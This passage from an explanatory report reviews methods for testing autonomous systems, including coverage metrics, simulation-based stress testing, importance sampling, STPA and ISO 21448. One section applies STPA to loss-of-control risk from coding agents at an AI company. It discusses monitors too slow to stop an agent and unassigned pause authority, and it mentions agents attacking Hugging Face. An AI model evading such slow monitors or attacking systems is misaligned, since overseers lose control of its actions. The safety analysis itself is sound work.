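A value of 0 means that the training data contain every combination in the new data, and a value of 1 means that they contain none of them. Higher values are therefore worse, despite the measure's name.

The southern dataset had 21,151 images and the northern one 10,849. The researchers described each image by 12 features and divided the range of each feature into three equal parts, which gives 594 possible pairs of values. According to Kuhn's account of the study, 12 per cent of the pairs in the northern images were missing from the southern ones, while only 2 per cent of the pairs in the southern images were missing from the northern ones. The model trained on southern images lost accuracy on northern ones, but the model trained on northern images did not lose accuracy on southern ones, although it had learned from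 about half as many images.

The result fits the idea that variety matters more than quantity, which Uselis and colleagues also found with their image networks. But it is a single comparison, and even if coverage had nothing to do with accuracy, the larger gap would have appeared on the predicted side half the time by chance. Kuhn acknowledges that much more work is needed to understand the link.

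The measure also misses any combination absent from both datasets. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker give the example of a simulation in which a vehicle drives in snow under cloud and on dry roads in sunshine, but never in snow and sunshine. If the new data also lack that combination, set-difference coverage will be zero, even though the car may encounter it on the road.

### Whether missing pairs predict errors

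Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, ran a more controlled experiment. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits, then tested it on 10,000 images at each of several angles. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its position on a map that another network had made by placing similar images close together. They calculated set-difference coverage in both directions:

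| Rotation | Accuracy | Test pairs missing from training | Training pairs missing from test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% |

Cody and colleagues present as evidence that coverage predicts errors the steady rise, as accuracy falls, in the share of training pairs missing from the test images. However, the pairs that are new to the model are the test pairs missing from training, and their share hardly changes while accuracy drops sharply.

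The aircraft study supports the opposite version of the measure. The model that lost accuracy was the one whose new images had more pairs missing from training. The measure that worked for the digits would have been 2 per cent for that model and 12 per cent for the one that kept its accuracy, so the researchers would have predicted a loss of accuracy for the wrong model. Together, the two studies are weak evidence for either version.

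The correlation also depended on the choice of factors. In early trials without the map position, Cody and colleagues found no correlation, because rotating a digit barely changes its ink or its loops. The measure could not detect rotation until they found a factor that changed with it.

They obtained better evidence by dividing the rotated images into two groups. At 45 degrees, the network recognised 49 per cent of the images whose pairs had all occurred in training, but only 18 per cent of those with at least one new pair. The gap was similar or larger, in relative terms, at 60, 75 and 90 degrees. A new pair was therefore a real sign of a difficult image. (Two of the four factors depend on knowing which digit the image shows, so a tester could not use this method on unlabelled images.)

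At 45 degrees, three-quarters of the errors still came from images without any new pair of listed values. The network misread about 4,200 of these 8,317 images and about 1,400 of the other 1,683. The main cause was the angle itself, a new value of a factor that was not on the list.

Missing pairs were a poor guide to what data to add. When Cody and colleagues retrained the network only on rotated images with new pairs, it did no better on rotated images as a whole. Mixing 50 or 100 of these images into a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. Adding images from the same areas of the map worked better, whether or not each one contained a new pair. Cody and colleagues suggest that the images with new pairs were odd cases, and that a network needs ordinary examples around them to learn from.

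*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) extended the work to six public datasets, on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer, and three kinds of classifier. For each, it compared the test cases that the classifier got right with those it got wrong, calculating how many of the training combinations were missing from each group. The two groups differed in every case but one, and the difference was larger for more accurate classifiers.

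Much of this has a simpler explanation. An accurate classifier makes few errors, so the group of wrong answers is small, and a small group contains fewer combinations whatever its members are like. On the wine data, one classifier would have got about 30 of 36 test wines right in a typical trial, and the five or six it got wrong cannot contain as many combinations as the other 30. The exception also fits this explanation, because that classifier was right 48 per cent of the time and its two groups were almost equal in size. Cody and Freeman do not report any correction for group size, and without one their results cannot show that unfamiliar combinations caused the errors.

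### When all the pairs pass

A covering array can also miss failures because of how the tester has defined the factors. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested four models that answer questions about images. They altered the images in five ways, such as blur or noise, and the questions in five ways, such as typing errors or odd spacing, each at four strengths. This gave 20 versions of each image, 20 of each question and 400 combinations of the two, and they ran all of these for 1,500 questions.

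One model correctly answered "black" when the image was slightly blurred, and again when similar-looking characters replaced some letters in the question, but it answered "brown" when both changes were made. Such failures were rare but spread over many questions. On questions they had answered correctly in all 40 single-change tests, two Qwen models failed fewer than 0.6 per cent of the tests that combined changes, but they failed at least one such test on 26 to 29 per cent of those questions. When Wan and Wang repeated the failed tests, about 90 per cent failed again, so chance explains few of the failures.

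They then checked how many of the vulnerable questions a tester could find with only 25 joint tests each:

| How the tester chooses 25 tests | Vulnerable questions found |
|---|---|
| Covering array for pairs | 53–57% |
| Strongest disturbances first | 65–68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | About 80% |

The covering array did worst because Wan and Wang described each test by four factors, the type and strength of the image disturbance and the type and strength of the text disturbance. The 25 tests included every pair of these values, but they paired each type of image disturbance with each type of text disturbance at only one combination of strengths. The change from black to brown needed particular values of all four factors. If a tester used only two factors, the disturbed image and the disturbed question, the same failure would depend on just one pair of values, but covering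 every pair would take all 400 tests.

The learned order did better because failures clustered in the same places across models, but a tester without earlier results could not have used it. Starting with the strongest disturbances needs no earlier results, but testing only the extreme value of each range misses some failures. For the Qwen models, 11 to 14 per cent of the questions that passed all 25 tests at maximum strength failed at some weaker setting.

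### Order, chance and missing answers

A covering array includes combinations of conditions but ignores the order in which events happen. A *sequence covering array* is a set of sequences in which any t events occur in every possible order, though other events may come between them. Four events, A, B, C and D, can occur in 24 orders, but these six sequences are enough to put every three of them in every order:

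ADBC, BACD, BDCA, CABD, CDBA, DACB

*Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2025) used these sequences to rearrange the four answer options in multiple-choice questions given to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. At least one new order changed the model's answer to 21 per cent of marketing questions, 50 per cent of philosophy questions and 98 per cent of algebra questions. For four subjects, the researchers also tried every other order. The six sequences had found between 78 and 100 per cent of the questions whose answers changed in the full set of orders, with about a quarter of the tests.

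Some of these changes probably had nothing to do with order. The model got only 21 per cent of the algebra questions right, which is no better than guessing, and a model that guesses will often change its answer even when the order stays the same. Chandrasekaran and colleagues noticed that it sometimes did this. They conclude that testers may need to include each combination several times, whereas conventional software needs it only once. If a combination causes a failure one time in ten, a tester has to try it 29 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure. Repeating the 20,000 tests in the earlier example 29 times would take 580,000 runs.

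Most tests of autonomous systems require somebody to decide whether each result is correct, but nobody can do this by hand for thousands of generated tests. Chandrasekaran and colleagues avoided this problem by checking only whether the model's answer stayed the same when the options were reordered, since their order should not matter. This check needs no answer key, but a model that always gives the same wrong answer passes it. It also works only for changes that should make no difference. When rain begins, a car should still detect a pedestrian, but it should also slow down, and the tester needs a separate rule for how much.

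For driving, a sequence covering array might vary whether a pedestrian steps into the road before or after another car brakes, but not how much time passes between the two events. In the San Francisco crash, the Nissan hit the woman 2.4 seconds after she left the Cruise car's lane. If it had hit her after ten seconds, the Cruise car might already have passed. A tester can add the gap as another factor, but then has to divide it into ranges, and a range of "one to five seconds" could contain both a crash and a near miss.

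## Searching simulations for failures

A search uses earlier results to choose the next test, whereas a tester who divides a time gap into ranges has to choose the ranges before seeing any results. To search, the tester simulates a drive, scores how close the car came to failing, changes the conditions and runs the simulation again, building on the changes that brought the car closer to failure.

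In a simplified version of the San Francisco crash, a second car knocks a pedestrian into the path of an automated car doing 17.6 mph. If the second car hits her ten seconds after she leaves the automated car's lane, the automated car is about 60 metres past her. With a delay of six seconds it is about 28 metres past, and with three seconds about 5 metres. The score worsens as the delay shrinks, so the search keeps shortening the delay until it reaches the collision at about 2.4 seconds. A fixed list of tests at four and eight seconds would have missed the collision.

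A search can change many factors at once, including when events happen. A *genetic algorithm* keeps the runs that came closest to failure, mixes their settings and changes a few at random. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and can react to the car during a run. Neither method is guaranteed to find the worst case.

### Three tasks for one simulator

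*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks. *Falsification* means finding any combination of random factors, such as the weather, sensor errors and the movements of other road users, that makes the system fail. *Most-likely failure analysis* means finding the most probable of these failing combinations. *Failure probability estimation* means estimating the total probability of all of them.

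Success at one task does not guarantee success at the others. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave other possible failures unexplored. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that estimating the probability of failure also accomplishes the other two tasks, because it requires finding failures and knowing how likely each one is. But estimating this probability is usually the hardest of the three tasks.

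### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for the most likely failure and applies it to software that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions. The *state* is all the information needed to continue the simulation from a given moment, including the aircraft's positions and speeds and the contents of the software's memory. A *disturbance* is any random change in the surroundings, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next step. Testers use data or expert knowledge to build a model of p(x | s), the probability of disturbance x in state s.

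At each time step, a learning program observes the state and chooses a disturbance. The simulator moves forward, the system under test reacts as it normally would, and the learner receives a reward:

| When | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run ends in a failure | A constant, zero or higher |
| The run ends without a failure | −d, where d measures how far the run was from failing |
| Any other step | log p(x \| s) |

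The logarithm steers the learner toward likely failures. Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so the path with the highest total is also the most probable. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian if she hesitates and a sensor misjudges her distance, each with a probability of one in 100. It also hits her if she sprints straight at it, which has a probability of one in a million. All else being equal, the first path scores −4.6 − 4.6 = −9.2 and the second −13.8, so the learner favors the combination of two fairly ordinary events.

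Without this preference, the results would be nearly useless. Another driver can almost always cause a collision by swerving into the car's lane at the last moment, so a search for any collision would keep finding this one.

The penalty for ending without a failure has to be large. If the penalty for a near miss were only one point, the learner would score better with a near miss than with a collision. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) give an example with a car at a crosswalk, where the penalty is 100,000 plus 10,000 times the final distance between car and pedestrian. The distance term makes the penalty smaller for attempts that come closer to a collision.

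The collision avoidance software was a prototype of ACAS X, the planned successor to the system airliners then carried. It was a compiled program whose memory Lee and colleagues could not read, so they had the learner choose *seeds*, the numbers that start the simulator's random number generator. Because the same seeds always produce the same run, the learner could return to any earlier moment by replaying them, and engineers could replay any failure it found.

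#### Eighteen near collisions

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated runs for each. In 18 encounters, the search found a run in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The researchers had chosen starting positions likely to lead to a conflict, and the learning algorithm then chose the disturbances, so 18 per cent is not an estimate of how often the software fails. In the other 82 encounters, the researchers could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed one.

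Several of the failures depended on timing. In one, the software advised a pilot to climb while that aircraft was above the other. The simulated pilot took five seconds to respond, during which the two aircraft crossed in altitude, so the pilot began to climb from below. The software later reversed its advice, but the reversal was too late because of the pilot's delay, and the aircraft came dangerously close 36 seconds into the encounter. A list of conditions such as "crossing paths" and "slow response" that left out the timing would probably also describe harmless encounters.

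The method can also compare two versions of a system. Lee and colleagues ran two simulators in parallel from the same seeds and rewarded the learner for making one system fail while the other stayed safe. A developer could use this before releasing an update to look for faults the previous version did not have.

Koren and colleagues say that the probability of the most likely failure bounds how likely failures are, because every other failure is at most as likely. This limits the probability of each individual path to failure, not their combined probability. If the most likely path has a probability of one in a billion but a million paths are about as likely, the system fails about once in 1,000 runs.

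### A hundred million runs

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to draw conditions at random, as often as they occur in service, and count the failures. If each run fails with probability p, the share of failures in N runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

√((1 − p)/(pN)), or about 1/√(pN) when p is small

For a relative error of 10 per cent, pN has to be 100, which means running enough simulations to see about 100 failures. If p is one in a million, that takes 100 million runs. One truck simulator described below took about 26 hours for 2,000 runs, and at that speed 100 million runs would take about 150 years.

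Importance sampling can need far fewer runs. The tester draws each one from a new distribution q, in which dangerous conditions are more common than in the real one, p, and corrects for this by giving the run the weight p(x)/q(x). The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the number of all runs:

P = (1/N) × Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the runs that failed

Suppose a car fails only when three independent conditions coincide, and each is present in one run in 100. The failure probability is one in a million. The tester now simulates each condition in half of all runs:

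| Conditions present | Share of runs in service | Share of runs in simulation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.03% | 12.5% | 7.76 |
| One | 2.94% | 37.5% | 0.078 |
| Two | 0.0297% | 37.5% | 0.00079 |
| All three | 0.0001% | 12.5% | 0.000008 |

In 800 runs, about 100 will fail, each with a weight of 0.000008. The weights sum to 0.0008, and dividing by 800 gives an estimated failure rate of one in a million. The relative error is about 9 per cent, slightly better than 100 million ordinary runs would give.

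#### When the sampling distribution is wrong

This works so well because the tester knew which conditions to make common. Suppose the car also fails whenever a fourth condition is present, which happens in one run in 100,000, and the tester has left that condition at its natural rate. The true failure probability is now 11 in a million. But the fourth condition has less than a 1 per cent chance of appearing even once in 800 runs, so the tester will almost certainly report one in a million, with an error of 9 per cent.

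If the fourth condition did appear, the estimate could be worse. A single failure in a run with that condition and none of the other three would have a weight of 7.76 and raise the estimate to about one in 100. The errors would average out over a very large number of repetitions, but a tester who runs the study once gets either an underestimate that looks reliable or a large overestimate. Drawing half the runs from the real distribution would prevent the large overestimate, because no weight could then exceed 2, but it would not reveal the fourth condition. If the tester had left that condition out of the simulation, no number of runs would correct the estimate.

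The ideal q would produce only failures, each in proportion to how often it occurs. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so one run would be enough to estimate it. But constructing this q requires already knowing the failure probability, so practical methods approximate it using the failures found so far.

*Subset simulation* breaks the rare event into more common stages. Suppose one run in 100 brings a car within ten metres of a pedestrian, one in 100 of those brings it within three metres, and one in 100 of those ends in a collision. The probability of a collision is then one in a million. If the tester could draw independent runs at each stage, about 90,000 runs in total would estimate that probability with a 10 per cent error. But the method also depends on the stages leading to the failure, and a car that hits someone it never detected may show no sign of trouble until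 the last moment.

### A commercial truck and its sensor errors

Until recently, researchers had tried these methods mostly on simple driving programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) tested the driving software of Torc Robotics, which develops automated trucks. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the search added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

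They compared random errors with two kinds of search, adaptive stress testing and *diffusion-based failure sampling*. The second trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs so far, uses it to produce new ones, and repeats.

| Method | Runs in the final test | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

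Each search had also used about 1,000 training runs. Torc's software was far more reliable than a simple driving model, which crashed in 40.1 per cent of its runs with random errors. Still, after 2,000 runs without a collision, the failure rate could be as high as about one in 670, at 95 per cent confidence.

The 94.6 per cent figure measures how well the learner had been trained to cause collisions and is almost no guide to how often the truck would have one. Despite the title of their paper, Warner and colleagues did not weight the failures to estimate a probability. They used the searches to find failures, and both found them when random testing had not.

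Adaptive stress testing is meant to find likely failures, but it did this less well than diffusion-based sampling, which produced collisions that were more varied and far more probable under the assumed error model. Adaptive stress testing had converged on similar collisions, a problem known as *mode collapse*, and it added errors to the right that the collision did not need. In principle its reward favours the most likely path, but the learner may never find it.

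Warner and colleagues attributed five of the nine collisions that diffusion-based sampling found to the planning software. They judged the other four impossible to avoid with the truck's brakes.

### Near misses as starting points

*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) starts from simulated drives without a collision. Its tool, Foresee, searches each drive for moments when another road user nearly crossed the car's path. It cuts out a few seconds around each one, swaps the other vehicle for a different model or changes its steering, and reruns the clip.

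Foresee was tested on two driving systems, InterFuser and Transfuser, in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. With ten-second clips, it found about 94 collisions for InterFuser, compared with 65 for a method that looks for unfamiliar camera images and 33 for clips chosen at random. For Transfuser, the figures were 28, 23 and 21, so its advantage over random choice was slight. An exhaustive search of InterFuser's drives, with a clip around almost every second, found about 233 collisions. Foresee found 40 per cent as many in a tenth of the time.

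Naziri and Stocco also asked what turned near misses into collisions. They measured the distance between the vehicles, their relative speed and the time to collision if neither changed course, then trained a classifier to predict failures from these three values. They concluded that failures came from combinations of factors and "rarely stemmed from a single extreme factor". In one type of scenario, for example, the danger came from a short distance combined with a low relative speed.

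This is weak evidence that combinations matter. When the classifier predicted a failure, it was right only 12 to 41 per cent of the time, so the combinations it had learned do not explain the failures well. Some are also hard to interpret. One rule linked failures to vehicles more than 150 metres apart with over 1,482 seconds to a collision, which is far from a near miss. Something the three measurements left out may have caused the failures, such as the steering change that Foresee made. Foresee drew the new steering angle at random from the whole range that the simulator accepts, although Naziri and Stocco describe the change as slight. Collisions with the side of another vehicle were the most common kind, as one would expect if some of those vehicles had turned into the car.

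### Passing the hard test and failing the easy one

A search that moves towards more dangerous conditions relies on danger rising steadily. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested this assumption on eight openly available driving systems. In merges, lane changes and two kinds of intersection, they varied the distance to an approaching vehicle and the length of free road beyond the crossing point.

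One test can be defined as harder than another if every safe response to the harder test would also be safe in the easier one. For example, any way of pulling out that is safe when another car is 40 metres away would also be safe when that car is 60 metres away. If passing a harder test guaranteed that a driving system would pass every easier one, engineers could test only the hardest cases that a car can physically handle.

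Five of the eight systems broke this rule, including all four that rely on one neural network from sensors to driving decisions. In the scenario types where this happened, they failed 1.7 to 7.3 per cent of tests after passing harder ones. One of the five, LMDrive, also changed its decision because of a car that should have made no difference. It merged ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point, but waited when Li and colleagues added a second car behind the first, at 45 metres.

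LMDrive's hesitation was not itself dangerous. But a search guided by near misses could overlook the failures in easier tests, where the car appears safe. Random tests spread across the whole range would be more likely to find them. Most failures, however, were close to the point where pulling out becomes possible, which a guided search would cover. At intersections with yield signs, seven of the eight systems failed between 47.5 and 71.5 per cent of tests because they misjudged this point.

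### Crashes that the other driver caused

Many simulated collisions reveal nothing about the system under test because other vehicles cause them. Li and colleagues cite a manual review which found that other vehicles had caused 151 of 192 accidents produced by a tool called AV-Fuzzer. Other vehicles also caused all 1,109 accidents produced by another method, which placed vehicles at random and moved them at constant speed.

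In *Dynasto* (March 2026), Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an opposing driver, giving it a large reward only for collisions that the automated car should have avoided. A collision did not count if the opponent had cut in or braked without leaving a safe distance, or had accelerated into the car from behind. They then used a genetic algorithm to replay the opponent's successful manoeuvres from different starting positions, lanes and speeds.

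Klück and colleagues published a comparison of combinatorial, search-based and random testing in 2023. The newer comparison by Humeniuk and colleagues leaves out covering arrays but ranks several search methods, each given 4,000 test runs. A genetic algorithm found more valid failures than either random actions or an opponent rewarded for every collision. An opponent rewarded for valid collisions found even more, and adding the search over starting conditions raised the number it found by a further 60 to 70 per cent. What the tester counted as a failure therefore mattered as much as how sophisticated the search was.

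However, someone has to decide what a safe distance is. Humeniuk and colleagues assumed that the automated car reacts within 0.2 seconds and brakes as hard as the car in front. If both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph), their formula gives a safe distance of only ten metres, which the car covers in 0.4 seconds. Many human drivers would call that a dangerous cut-in. With a longer assumed reaction time, some of the failures counted as valid would be classed as the opponent's fault.

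A strict rule about which crashes count can also exclude failures that matter. Li and colleagues argue that a crash with a driver who runs a stop sign should not count against the automated car. That is reasonable for assigning blame, but a tester who discarded every crash caused by another driver would have discarded the one at Williston, where the truck driver failed to yield. Real drivers break traffic rules at a measurable rate. Adaptive stress testing can include these violations at that rate, and testers can then check separately whether a better car could have avoided the crash or reduced the harm.

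### Fifty-two accidents and four failures

A search that has found one failure easily finds it again with small changes. Li and colleagues describe a tool called DoppelTest that generated 330 scenarios, of which 52 ended in accidents, but only four of those accidents were distinct. The other 48 repeated them with differences that didn't affect how the car should drive. A developer who compared two versions of a car by counting accidents could mistake one repeated fault for dozens of different ones.

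Humeniuk and colleagues dealt with this by turning each failure into a sequence of events, such as "the other car cuts in, then brakes, then they collide". They counted the events they would have to add, remove or replace to turn one sequence into another, and grouped sequences that needed few changes. About 200 failures for each driving system fell into about 12 patterns, including changing lanes into a car alongside and not braking for a slowing car ahead. Warner and colleagues similarly reduced 300 truck collisions to three patterns of sensor error, and replaying those patterns caused collisions again.

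The number of patterns depends on how similar two failures must be to count as the same pattern, much as the number of factors behind an accident depends on how finely an investigator divides them. Humeniuk and colleagues set their similarity threshold using about 100 examples they had sorted by hand into seven groups. A developer can decide what to repair without knowing exactly whether there are 10 patterns or 15, but this uncertainty makes the count a poor measure of safety.

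### Factors missing from the simulator

A search can't find a failure that depends on something the simulator leaves out. Humeniuk and colleagues used a flat, two-dimensional highway with two vehicles and gave the driving system exact positions and speeds, so their search could not have found a failure caused by a pale trailer against a bright sky. Lee and colleagues assumed that sensors were perfect and that pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay. CARLA's ten standard maps contain only two roundabouts, according to Li and colleagues, so randomly chosen routes will rarely include one.

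A simulation can also include a factor but model it unrealistically. Warner and colleagues assumed sensor errors as large as the safety requirements would allow, rather than measuring those of real truck sensors. They reasoned that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe. They also scored the errors as if each were independent of the one before. The collisions needed errors that stayed in the same direction, which is extremely improbable if each error is independent. But a badly aligned sensor can be wrong in the same direction for a whole trip, and for a truck with such a sensor, these collisions would be much more likely than their scores indicate. Warner and colleagues left the difference between simulated and real sensors for later work.

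Modeling errors do less harm when engineers are searching for failures than when they are estimating how likely those failures are. Engineers can recreate a simulated failure on a test track, with a dummy in place of the pedestrian, and see whether the real car fails too. They can't check a probability of one in a million this way. If three independent conditions are each twice as common in service as the model assumes, their combination is eight times as common, and importance sampling will give a precise estimate that is too low by a factor of eight.

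## Hazard analysis, operating limits and run-time detection

Testers who use covering arrays or simulation searches cannot deliberately vary a factor that nobody has listed, such as the time a remote operator takes to answer. Analysts can find some of these factors by working out how a system could do harm before testing begins. Two established ways to do this are STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis method, and the procedure in ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles. Neither guarantees a complete list, so engineers also restrict where a system may operate and try to make it detect unfamiliar conditions.

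### STPA on a delivery robot

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company in coastal Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Parked cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled them, and they held up the ferries until tow trucks could remove them. The device had worked as designed. Its testers could have tried every combination of key, door and engine states and still missed the problem if they hadn't considered that the cars might travel by ferry.

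STPA starts from the harm and works backwards in four steps. Suppose a company is building a delivery robot that travels along pavements and crosses roads at traffic lights. If someone steps close in front of it, the robot stops and waits for a remote operator to confirm that the way is clear.

The analysts begin by naming the *losses* they want to prevent, such as an injury or a damaged car. They then name the *hazards*, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. One hazard is that the robot is in the road when cars have a green light. Leveson and Thomas advise against mentioning components at this stage, because an analyst who writes "brake failure" may overlook the other ways the robot could end up in the road.

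Next, the analysts draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. The operator tells the robot when it may resume and receives video from it. The robot's software commands the wheels and receives camera images and its own position. Drawing the diagram can immediately reveal a gap, in this case that the operator can see the path ahead but not how long the traffic light will stay green.

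In the third step, the analysts take each command and ask when it would be dangerous. Leveson and Thomas list four ways, which they say cover every possibility. For the command to drive forward, they might produce these examples:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The robot stays in the road as the lights change |
| Given | The robot drives while a child is in front of it |
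| Given too early, too late or out of order | The robot resumes too late to clear the road |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The robot stops with its back half still in the road |

The last step is to explain how each of these could happen, such as the robot resuming too late. The robot needs 8 seconds to cross, and the lights allow 20 seconds. Halfway across, a pedestrian walks in front of it and it stops, as it should. The operator answers after 15 seconds, which is within the company's limit, and correctly confirms that the path is clear. The robot reaches the kerb 23 seconds after it set off, three seconds after the lights changed.

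The company can test this scenario by stopping the robot partway across, delaying the operator's reply by 15 seconds, and checking whether the robot leaves the road in time. Separate tests of the parts would all pass, since the robot stops for people, crosses in 8 seconds and gets a reply within 15. A failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which examines the effects of each component failing, would probably include an operator who never replies, but not one who replies on time. The fault is in the 15-second limit, because crossing takes 8 of the 20 seconds and the pause can therefore last at most 12, wherever in the road it happens. Testers can add the operator's delay and the length of the green light to their covering array, or use a search to vary them.

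Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts often list single causes, such as "late video", instead of writing a scenario. They then miss how causes combine, and the analysis becomes little more than an FMEA. STPA also considers only the worst case and gives no probabilities, and analysts are not allowed to drop an entry because a safeguard already exists. A team can finish with a long list of scenarios and still have to work out which ones happen often enough to test first.

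### Whether STPA finds more than older methods

Leveson and Thomas write that STPA has been compared many times with older techniques, including FMEA and fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back to combinations of component failures. They say that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, at a lower cost. They also report that in some comparisons the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found the cause.

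The blind comparisons are the most persuasive evidence, but Leveson developed STPA, and the handbook cites presentations at STPA workshops as support. A longer list of scenarios is also not necessarily better. In an independent comparison, similar teams would analyse the same system for the same amount of time, and researchers would then count how many of their scenarios later occurred or could be reproduced in a test. There is still good reason to expect STPA to have some advantage. A slide published by INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, shows only STPA covering unsafe behaviour that involves no failure, and the robot's late crossing is an example of such behaviour.

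The results also depend on who does the analysis. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends that several teams write requirements independently, and treats agreement between them as a sign that the requirements are sound. The overlap between teams can also help to estimate what they have all missed. If one team finds 40 factors and another finds 30, with 20 in common, they have found 50 in total. If they worked independently, the first team's finding 20 of the second team's 30 suggests that it found about two-thirds of all the factors. That would put the total at about 60, with ten still undiscovered. But the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made the same mistakes without talking to one another. If analysts also tend to miss the same factors, more than ten will remain undiscovered.

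### Coding agents inside an AI company

In June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA to an imaginary AI company that uses agents to write its own code. The company already had safeguards broadly like those that leading developers describe in public, such as automated monitoring, restricted environments and human review of code. One of the eight hazards in the analysis was that the safeguards do not match what the deployed model can do.

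Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with two related methods. The first, STECA, is used to check an early description of a system for missing controllers and feedback. They applied it to published safety frameworks and regulations, which described monitoring and access controls in some detail but assigned nobody to four tasks, including assessing catastrophic risk and pausing or restricting a system. The documents named someone who could expand the use of a model, but nobody who could reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have such people without saying so. The second method, FRAM, is used to study how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a hazard. Their FRAM analysis suggested that safeguards could gradually lose their independence and accuracy without any single control failing.

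The monitoring they modelled could also take 30 minutes to respond. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time, so the monitor could work perfectly and still be too late. A developer could measure this delay by having an agent perform a harmless but forbidden action and timing how long someone with the authority to stop the agent takes to do so. An evaluation of the model alone would not include that delay.

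These findings resemble what happened at OpenAI, where warnings in May did not reach the staff who restarted the evaluations in July. The resemblance is weak evidence that STPA can predict failures, because slow responses and unclear responsibility would fit many accidents. Carlucci and colleagues present their work as exploratory and acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards.

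### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with vehicles that cause harm although nothing in them has broken. Its subject is the absence of unreasonable risk from *functional insufficiencies*. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains the two kinds. A specification insufficiency is a gap in what engineers asked for, like the missing provision for jaywalkers in Uber's software. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, like a camera's inability to see through fog. Either kind leads to a hazard only in scenarios with particular triggering conditions, so developers have to look for those conditions.

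The scope includes foreseeable misuse by drivers, such as trusting the automation too much and not paying attention. It also includes help from remote staff where that can lead to hazards. ISO leaves ordinary faults to another standard, ISO 26262, and excludes cybersecurity.

The standard divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: engineers have shown that the vehicle copes | Area 2: engineers know that the vehicle fails |
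| Unknown | Area 4: the vehicle would cope, but nobody has checked | Area 3: the vehicle would fail, and nobody knows |

The aim is to move scenarios out of area 3 (unknown and unsafe). *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a way to do this for a simulated navigation system. A program generates layouts with features such as clutter, narrow passages and hidden objects, then runs the system in each. When the system crosses a safety boundary, engineers record the layout as a known unsafe scenario (area 2), change the design and test again until the risk is acceptable (area 1). The method turns words like "clutter" into tests that a computer can run, but scenarios that depend on factors the layouts cannot represent stay in area 3.

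Developers must also show that the risk remaining in area 3 is acceptable, although by definition they cannot list what it contains. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), they set acceptance criteria, test the known scenarios, and then provide evidence that the unknown ones meet the criteria too. After release, they check whether their estimate was accurate. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives one criterion, a risk no greater than that of a competent human driver. It also says that teams can translate such criteria into required levels of scenario coverage and statistical confidence.

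The Good–Turing estimate suits this problem well. It estimates the rate of problems of kinds not yet seen by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the distance driven. The two imaginary cars described earlier each failed about once every 100,000 miles, one with ten kinds of problem and the other with 1,000. After 10 million miles, the first car would have had each of its ten problems about ten times, so almost none would have appeared only once, and the estimate would be close to zero. The second would have had about 90 problems exactly once. Dividing 90 by 10 million gives one new kind of problem about every 110,000 miles, which is also the true rate. Engineers could therefore tell the cars apart by counting the problems that had appeared once, provided they kept recording each situation after fixing it. The estimate is valid only if later driving resembles the test, and it changes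 if engineers sort problems into broader or narrower kinds.

ISO published the standard in June 2022. It is still current, but ISO has listed it for revision since October 2025.

### Drawing the limits more tightly

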